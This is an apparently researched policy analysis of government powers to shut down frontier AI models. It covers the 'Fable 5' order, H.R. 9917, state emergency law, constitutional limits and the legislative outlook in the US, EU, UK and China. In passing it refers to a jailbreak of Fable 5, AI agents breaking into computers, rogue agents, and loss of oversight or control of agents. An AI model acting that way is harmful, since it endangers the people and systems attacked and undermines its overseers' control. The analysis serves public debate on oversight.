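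A shutdown does the least harm when the model is still in an internal test. OpenAI could have stopped its July tests without interrupting any customer's work, and the same was true of Anthropic's tests. Officials could act on weaker evidence in such cases, since a mistaken order would waste some researchers' time but wouldn't disrupt a hospital. However, the testing exclusion in H.R. 9917 would make these shutdowns the hardest for the Secretary to order.

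## What limits should bind an emergency power

Officials with an emergency power may leave a dangerous system running, or they may shut down a safe one because the evidence misled them or because they wanted to punish the company. Most limits that make wrongful shutdowns rarer also make it harder to stop a real danger. If officials needed a judge's permission first, they would issue fewer bad orders, but they might act too late to stop an attack that lasted three days.

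Days before the Fable 5 order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that he also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told *Reason* that a shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve the problems it is meant for.

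### How much evidence an order should need

The longer an emergency order lasts, the stronger the evidence officials should need to justify it. Suppose that a shutdown costs users $100 million a day and would prevent a $10 billion disaster if the danger is real. A three-day shutdown costs $300 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance of disaster is above 3 per cent. A 30-day shutdown costs $3 billion, so the chance would have to be above 30 per cent. This hypothetical example suggests that the law should let officials act briefly on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence for an extension.

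A milder order, such as one that disables a single capability and leaves the rest of the model running, disrupts users less and needs less evidence to justify it. Rasser complains that the United States has no standard set of proportionate remedies and falls back on blunt tools such as emergency export controls.

A mistaken shutdown can also increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. The think tank CEPA argues that the Fable 5 order, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, hurt cyber defenders.

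All this assumes that officials are honestly trying to weigh the danger. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Neither fact proves a political motive, but a cost-benefit test would not deter an official who had such a motive and applied the test himself, so somebody else has to see the evidence. Even a supporter of AI oversight, writing in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, called export controls the "least answerable instrument" the administration had.

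### The Atlantic Council's proposal

An Atlantic Council column on the Fable 5 order proposes a stricter procedure. The executive branch would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before ordering a company to suspend public access to a model. It would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

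The column also proposes dividing the work between two agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models under agreements with developers, would conduct the safety review. The Commerce Department's export bureau could restrict a model only if the centre had made a written finding. This would make it harder for an official with a grudge to act alone, but both bodies belong to the Commerce Department and are overseen by the same secretary. The centre is also short of money and has no confirmed director.

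Companies might stop sharing information with the centre if their disclosures could lead to a shutdown. The column therefore recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. It also recommends that the government publish criteria that distinguish a fault the developer can patch from a national security emergency.

The requirement of ongoing harm is too strict. The government never published evidence of an attack using the Fable 5 jailbreak, so the column's standard would probably have blocked that order, as intended. But it would also block an order against a model that had just given testers working instructions for making a pathogen, until someone outside the test used them. California's proposed trigger, compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, handles this case better.

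The 30-day limit is too generous for a first order. Fable 5 came back after nineteen days, so the limit would not have shortened its suspension. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days, although the judge can extend it once for good cause. The renewal test also needs adjusting. If a developer failed to fix the fault, officials would have no new evidence, but proof that the old danger remained should be enough to renew the order.

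A renewal requirement is a weak limit if the officials who issued the order can renew it by themselves. Under the National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

### What governors can already do

A governor might try to use existing emergency statutes against an AI system. According to the Cato Institute, legislators wrote many of these state statutes for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but their definitions of a disaster cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, a governor can often suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

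California's Emergency Services Act lists "cyberterrorism" among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency, and it lets the governor commandeer private property, though not newspapers or broadcasters. If a swarm of AI agents took hospitals offline, the governor could argue that this power covers the data centre running them. No court has ruled on that question, and Newsom's experts clearly think a dedicated shutdown power needs legislation. A similar order in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, could cut off users in every state.

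The Cato Institute worries that fear of AI will make officials declare emergencies too readily. It cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought this significantly or moderately likely. It wants legislatures to reform their emergency statutes before a governor is tempted to use them:

- *Trigger*: a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a developer's unexamined warning would not be enough.
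- *Legislative approval*: a declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it.
- *Duration*: every later renewal would need a fresh vote and fresh evidence.
- *Scope*: the statute would list the tools available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

The Cato Institute says these limits would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis. That is true of the time limits, but requiring an independent finding before the governor can act might delay a response. In those hours the developer's own warning may be the only evidence, and METR needed six days at OpenAI to investigate an attack that had already ended. It would make more sense to require an independent finding for an extension than for the first order. UA.News reports that under a proposal from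 California's experts, licensed organisations would assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would make an independent finding easier to obtain, because some independent evidence might exist before an emergency began.

Legislative approval is also harder to get when the legislature is out of session. The Texas legislature, for example, normally meets for 140 days every two years. For most of the two years, a governor would have to call a special session within two weeks or let the order lapse.

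### Lessons from Michigan and Pennsylvania

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan used a 1945 law to keep extending the state of emergency without the legislature's consent. In October 2020 the state's Supreme Court struck the law down by four votes to three. The majority objected that the law required only that her orders be "reasonable" and "necessary", and that it let the emergency last until she declared it over. Within days, the state's health director used a public health statute to reimpose many of the same restrictions.

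Pennsylvania's legislature voted in June 2020 to end the governor's emergency declaration, but the state's Supreme Court held that the resolution needed his signature, and he vetoed it. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that a declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one sooner without the governor's agreement. Kentucky and Ohio also adopted limits.

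The Cato Institute concludes that these reforms came too late and were more partisan than necessary, because everybody already knew which governor they would restrain. Michigan's experience also suggests that legislators should check which other powers an official could use in place of a restricted one. A strict AI shutdown law would achieve little if the Commerce Department could still send a letter like the one about Fable 5.

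Pennsylvania's experience shows why an emergency law should specify what happens if the legislature does nothing. Congress is in much the same position as Pennsylvania's legislature was in 2020, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive action by a vote that bypasses the president. Making an order expire unless Congress extends it is therefore a much stronger limit than letting Congress try to cancel it.

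A California appeals court upheld the state's emergency law in 2021, partly because the governor had to end an emergency as soon as possible and the legislature could vote to end it. The pandemic emergency still lasted almost three years. Newsom's experts would similarly require officials to rescind an AI shutdown once the imminent danger had passed, but a fixed expiry date would be easier to enforce.

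### Comparing four sets of limits

The table compares the AI Kill Switch Act that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Fable 5 order, the European Commission's power to withdraw a model and the Atlantic Council's design.

| | H.R. 9917 | Fable 5 order | EU withdrawal power | Atlantic Council design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident "has occurred" | No published standard | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | "Broad, ongoing harm" |
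| Who makes the finding | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Commerce Secretary | European Commission | Standards centre, before the export bureau acts |
| Published reasons | – | – | – (the company receives exact reasons) | Public criteria, but no express duty to publish the finding |
| Notice | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Reportedly as little as 90 minutes for the company to comply | Normally at least 10 working days for the company to respond; can come afterwards if urgent | Committees within 48 hours; company's notice period left open |
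| Duration | – | – (access returned after 19 days) | – | 30 days, renewable |
| Appeal and court review | Reply from the Secretary within 5 days; appeals court, with no deadline | Limited court review | EU courts, which can suspend a decision | Appeal process left open |

Only the Atlantic Council's design has a fixed expiry date, and none of the four expressly requires officials to tell the public why they shut down a particular model. Under H.R. 9917, reporters might not learn the reasons later, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws. The government did not publicise the Fable 5 letter, according to Just Security, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it.

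An empty cell is less serious where general law fills the gap. EU institutions must give reasons for binding decisions, and EU courts can review whether a measure is proportionate. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act usually lets a court set aside arbitrary agency action. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that Anthropic used that argument against the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. But Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review, so a company that challenges an export order has to argue mainly that officials exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution. The gaps in the Fable 5 column are therefore the most worrying.

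A missing expiry date matters more when courts are slow. The D.C. Circuit took seven months to decide TikTok's challenge to the law that threatened to ban it, even on an expedited schedule. A company appealing to the same court under H.R. 9917 could lose most of a model's commercial life before the judges ruled.

A short expiry date creates a different problem, because an order may lapse before any court examines it. The Fable 5 controls, for example, ended before a judge could rule on Legion LegalTech's lawsuit. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring a judge's approval for any extension beyond the first two weeks. Officials could still act immediately, but they would have to justify a long shutdown to a judge while it was still in effect.

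Customers have the least protection, because H.R. 9917 lets only the company that received the order appeal. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), but the bill would not let a customer like Legion petition the Secretary.

### Due process when the hearing comes afterwards

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law, which often requires a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake, and the government's reasons for acting without more procedure.

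The private interest in a frontier model can be large. Syracuse Law Review's *When AI Ethics Collide with National Security* reports Anthropic's estimate that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation alone could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A later hearing may not repair the damage, as Legion argues in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

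The government's best precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close a mine that endangered the public, because the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The Secretary of the Interior had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and a closure order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing.

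H.R. 9917 has the same five-day deadline, but the Secretary may meet it by saying nothing, and the bill requires neither a hearing nor an expiry date. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed New York to suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not ensure a prompt hearing afterwards. A court would probably uphold an urgent order under H.R. 9917 that lasted a week, but a six-month shutdown without a hearing would be much harder to defend.

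One weakness of the Fable 5 order is that, by Anthropic's account in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Lutnick's letter gave no specific national security rationale. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and rebut the unclassified evidence behind an order to give up its wind farms near an American naval base.

The government could reply that officials had spent hours discussing the jailbreak with Anthropic before sending the letter, so the company knew the problem and had a chance to respond. It could add that courts have long held that no one has a vested right to trade with foreigners. In September a D.C. Circuit panel also rejected Anthropic's due process argument about the supply-chain designation. These are serious arguments, but a telephone call is a poor substitute for written evidence when the two sides disagree about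 how dangerous the jailbreak was.

Legion would have had a weaker due process claim than Anthropic. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew their nursing home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. The government could make the same argument about a developer's customers.

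### Whether a shutdown restricts speech

A Cato Institute essay argues that the First Amendment protects much of what people do with AI, and that a president could use a broad shutdown power against a model he considered "too woke". Whether the Constitution protects a model's answers is unsettled. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally does, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that it does not, because the answers do not communicate anybody's message. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output.

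The government doesn't need to win that argument. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that people were using for prostitution, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. Officials could make the same argument about a model whose agents were breaking into computers. In January 2025, the Court upheld the TikTok law. It assumed the law raised First Amendment concerns, but found that protecting Americans' data from China was a sufficient reason, unrelated to what people said on the app.

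The TikTok ruling offers only limited support for an emergency order, because Congress had passed a law about that specific danger and given the company about nine months to find a buyer. An order aimed at a model's answers, rather than its agents' actions, would also face a stricter test. The government could probably justify blocking instructions for making a nerve agent, but it would struggle to explain why it had to block everything else the model could write.

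A company can also claim that officials are punishing its own speech, which avoids the question of whether model outputs count as speech. Anthropic made this claim about the Pentagon's designation and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting*, relied on rulings against Trump's orders targeting law firms. The government usually argues that it would have acted regardless of the speech. In the Fable 5 case, it could point to Amazon's report of the jailbreak, which gave officials a reason to act that did not depend on Anthropic's opinions. A written finding would help a court decide whether that was the real reason.

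### How clearly Congress must delegate the power

Congress can let an agency make decisions if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The test is usually easy to pass. The Supreme Court last struck down federal statutes for failing it in 1935, and in June 2025 it rejected a challenge to the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. H.R. 9917 would probably pass too, because it defines a covered incident and requires a proportionate response. The power to redefine covered companies and technology every year is the bill's weakest part, because it lets the Secretary consider any factor they find relevant.

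State courts can be stricter, as Michigan's was. California's courts have been more lenient, but its legislators would still be wise to define an imminent catastrophic threat in some detail and include an expiry date.

The major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress, is a greater obstacle to orders under older laws. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. If the Commerce Department already had that authority over hosted models, the House would have had less reason to pass the bill.

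The government could answer that Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has. It could also cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The court's ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026 weakened that answer. An express shutdown statute would largely remove the problem. A developer fighting an order under H.R. 9917 would get little help from the doctrine and would have to argue that no covered incident had occurred.

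## How likely each direction is to become law

Congress has not passed an express shutdown statute that would settle most of these arguments, but some campaigners think binding rules are coming. Phil Aroneanu of the advocacy group Irreplaceable told AP that recent Republican proposals to slow AI down are the start of a wave. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute, is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago, partly because several states have been passing their own laws.

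Counting binding measures is a better test of a trend than counting bills and speeches, which politicians can produce easily. In 2026 California enacted laws on AI assessors, dismissals and medical judgment. South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 53 took effect that year, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

Other governments moved the opposite way. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the privacy group EPIC as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". It is therefore doubtful that the trend in laws on frontier developers, though real, extends to AI law in general.

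| Instrument | Direction | Status in December 2026 | Next date or step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on systemic-risk models | Safeguards | In force | Commission is questioning developers |
| EU AI Act, power to withdraw a model | Emergency intervention | In force | No announced use |
| California's SB 53 | Safeguards | In force | Legislature may widen it in 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Oversight and safeguards | In force | Grace period for fines lasts until at least January 2027 |
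| New York's RAISE Act | Safeguards | Enacted but not yet applicable | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Oversight | Enacted but not yet applicable | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight | Enacted but not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safeguards | Enacted; audits not yet applicable | Audits begin in 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency intervention and safeguards | Proposed | Lapses on 3 January 2027 |
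| FRONTIER Act | Safeguards and emergency intervention | Proposed | Lapses on 3 January 2027; rewrite under way |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause, licensing and ban | Proposed | Lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| California's shutdown power | Emergency intervention | Proposed by experts | Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December |
| UK cyber security bill, AI clause | Safeguards | Proposed | Before Parliament |
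| Executive Order 14409, early access to models | Safeguards | Voluntary for developers | – |
| White House Accord | Safeguards | Voluntary | External auditors due by 31 December |

Mandatory safeguards are furthest along. The EU and California already require them of frontier developers, and New York will from January. Several countries also have human oversight laws, but these mostly protect people from automated decisions and seldom cover frontier agents. Only the EU has an emergency intervention power written specifically for general-purpose models.

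### Votes in the next Congress

The federal bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, but their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next, friendlier Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, will help set the House's agenda as Democratic caucus chair. Broadband Breakfast reports that his colleagues elected him to the post, the party's fourth-highest in the House, on 18 November.

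His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties, who plan to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

The Democratic majorities are large enough to pass a bill through the House but too small to override a veto. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. The new caucus probably cannot supply that many.

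President Trump's view is therefore the biggest obstacle. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). But on 3 December he signed a bill that speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, including those that serve data centres. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) describes it as one of the rare cases of him working with Democrats. He will evidently sign a bipartisan bill touching on AI if it gives him something he wants.

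The president's main reason to sign a frontier AI bill would probably be pre-emption of state law. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, offers a possible trade in which developers accept federal audits and states lose the power to demand more. Lori Trahan's plan to let states keep stricter laws should win over Democrats who dislike that trade, but it also removes much of the president's reason to sign. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the plan.

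Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the March framework. He listed the framework's other priorities as protecting children, limiting electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. Democrats could agree to all of these without securing any audits or shutdown powers.

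They also have to decide who will write the legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes Senator John Hickenlooper's proposal for a select committee and Senator Chris Van Hollen's for a joint panel with the House. Van Hollen's plan should cause less delay because the existing committees would keep working on near-term bills. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not taken a side.

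### What voters said about AI

Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combines two subjects, so someone worried about a higher electricity bill and someone worried about human extinction could have given the same answer. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so local complaints probably explain much of the result.

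Congress has already addressed some of those complaints. Under the new permitting law, federal regulators will require operators of new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply. Legislators can now tell voters that they acted on AI, although the law does nothing about rogue agents.

The September AP-NORC poll is more relevant. It found that 64 per cent of Americans think AI has been developing "too fast", which suggests that members of Congress can support restraints without offending most voters. The poll does not show which restraint people prefer, because respondents could give that answer whether they wanted incident reports or a permanent ban.

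### The weeks before January

Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass his bill in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Senator John Kennedy was less hopeful in September, when he told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that passing an AI bill would certainly be impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the lame duck. He thought his own bill, which would leave companies in control of the kill switch, was the only one with a chance.

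A shortage of time is only part of the explanation, because Congress can evidently move quickly when both parties and the president agree. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a permitting bill, and Trump signed what appears to be the same bill 24 days later.

The annual defence bill is the other route for AI measures this month. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have approved adding the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to it. The three bills would restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Negotiators had not released the final text when she wrote, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

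The three bills concern who gets the hardware, so they would not make an American developer report an incident or stop an agent. They could still help with enforcement later. Senator Elizabeth Warren says the measures would require exported chips to be tagged to show which country they go to, and inspectors checking an international limit on training would need that kind of information.

If a safety bill stalls on its own in 2027, its sponsors will probably try to add it to that year's defence bill. It could still be removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill.

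### Europe's delayed and advancing rules

The EU is delaying the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems and more actively enforcing its rules on the most capable models. The delayed duties would affect many ordinary employers, banks and manufacturers, while the model rules affect a handful of large developers, most of them American. Fewer European companies therefore have a reason to resist the model rules.

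The Commission is still preparing for the postponed duties. Uuk reports that the Commission has published a draft template for assessing a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. Some users of these systems must complete the assessment from 2 December 2027. The draft is open for comment until 15 January. This work suggests officials expect to keep the new date, though legislators have already postponed the duties once and could do so again.

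The Commission already has the legal power to withdraw a frontier model, but it is uncertain whether the Commission will use it. Its second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic makes a formal evaluation in 2027 plausible. A withdrawal is much less likely, because officials have not published a finding against any model.

### The United Kingdom's cyber security bill

The British government has described the danger in stronger terms than most governments but has proposed little legislation. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI systems able to improve themselves had brought the world to a "tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI and asked other countries to agree on four principles, including human control and independent checks on developers. He also pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the risks.

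10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes these plans in detail but mentions only one piece of legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It does not propose a frontier AI bill or a power to shut models down. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

The cyber bill mainly covers essential services such as health, energy and water. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment about AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. The bill could cover a model's developer if an energy company or data centre relied on the model.

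Miller reads the amended bill more narrowly in *Cyber security*. He writes that the government could gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he may have a commercial interest in stronger rules. But he reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

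Both accounts could be right if officials gained broad powers but could use them only after a narrow kind of incident. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government plans to follow the amendment with secondary legislation and a consultation, so many details will remain open even after the bill passes. Neither account describes a power to switch off a model, but Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, has asked the government to consider adding kill switches.

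Some peers wanted more, and Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Such powers would give its work a firmer legal basis. The institute recently resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. A British law could require developers to cooperate as a condition of selling in Britain, though some might delay their products there. Smith cites research that found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU.

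### China's existing powers

Chinese regulators can already order a company to suspend an AI service offered to the public in China if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. This power comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, which also require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they probably would not cover an unreleased research model like the one in the Hugging Face attack.

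The country's general emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. The plan covers many kinds of emergency and does not set out a detailed procedure for stopping a frontier model. Separate rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report significant cyber incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Like other cybersecurity deadlines, these mainly apply to attacks on the reporting organisation's own network.

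Chinese officials can turn policy into binding rules without winning votes from an opposition party. The May 2026 guidelines on agents, which already call for further rules, are the most obvious candidate to become binding.

### International proposals and the Chernobyl precedent

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. The signatories want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Norway's prime minister compared this institution to the International Atomic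 Energy Agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

The appeal is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that it does not specify what level of capability would trigger action, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Trump told the UN the next day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

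Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December he called the need urgent but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the board would be set up. The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, whose recommendations are not legally binding and take effect only when members apply them domestically. A similar AI board could warn that a model was dangerous, but a national government would have to block the model.

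Britain wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. The United States and China have a more limited arrangement. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, Axios and Reuters reported that Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue. Such a channel gives officials someone to call when an AI agent from one country attacks computers in the other, but it does not by itself oblige them to call.

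The nuclear accident at Chernobyl shows how quickly states can agree on binding rules. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September. The convention took effect the following month. It requires a country to notify others promptly if an accident may send dangerous radioactive material across their borders, and to give them the information they need to limit the harm.

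The convention gave no international body the power to close a reactor and set no standards for running one. Notification of accidents involving nuclear weapons remained voluntary. States did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

Negotiators in 1986 also had advantages that AI diplomats lack. The IAEA had existed for 29 years and had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before. Radiation had reached other countries, whose scientists could measure it. If governments matched the 1986 pace after OpenAI's disclosure in the week of 20 July, they would adopt an agreement before the end of December. They are still discussing which institution to create, and Britain's target date is sixteen months after the disclosure.

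A similar AI convention would also depend on domestic law. In the Medicare case, it might have required the American government to warn Australia. But American officials could not have passed on a warning before OpenAI told them about the breach. Countries that want prompt international notice therefore need to make developers report incidents to national authorities first.

### A ranking of the likely outcomes

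Only 1 or 2 per cent of the bills introduced in a recent Congress have become law, although some others passed inside larger bills. The prospects for AI are better than that for a few prominent proposals and worse for the most drastic ones. From most to least likely:

1. *More safeguards in state law* are very likely in 2027. New York's law takes effect on 1 January, California's incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised fuller incident reporting, and Democrats have just taken full control of six more states.
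2. *Human oversight of high-risk uses in the EU* will probably apply from December 2027, with some risk of another delay. A law requiring tested human overseers for frontier agents is unlikely by then.
3. *A shutdown power in California* has a slightly better than even chance of enactment by the end of 2027. Becerra supports it, and his party controls the legislature. The bill would probably apply from 2028 at the earliest unless legislators passed it as an urgent measure.
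4. *Federal safeguards* have perhaps a one in four chance before January 2029. Incident reporting, or a duty on companies to keep their own off switch, would be easier to pass than compulsory audits.
5. *A federal emergency power written for AI* has perhaps a one in six chance over the same period. It is more likely to pass as part of a wider bill than alone. The FRONTIER Act's version would extend even to a developer's internal use of a model.
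6. *A federal pause or ban* has less than a one in fifty chance while Trump is president.

A deadly incident that investigators traced to an AI agent would make every federal measure more likely to pass, and the history of Chernobyl suggests that reporting duties would come first. A deal between Trahan and Obernolte on pre-emption would help federal safeguards most. But a deal that set a ceiling on state rules could displace some of the state laws at the top of the ranking. A court ruling for the administration in its campaign against state AI laws could also displace those laws, without putting any federal duty in their place.

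The White House Accord will provide an earlier test. If all six companies hire auditors by 31 December and publish credible results, Republicans will have a good argument for leaving the system voluntary. If several miss the deadline, it will be harder to ignore the companies' own suggestion that Congress might turn the commitments into law.
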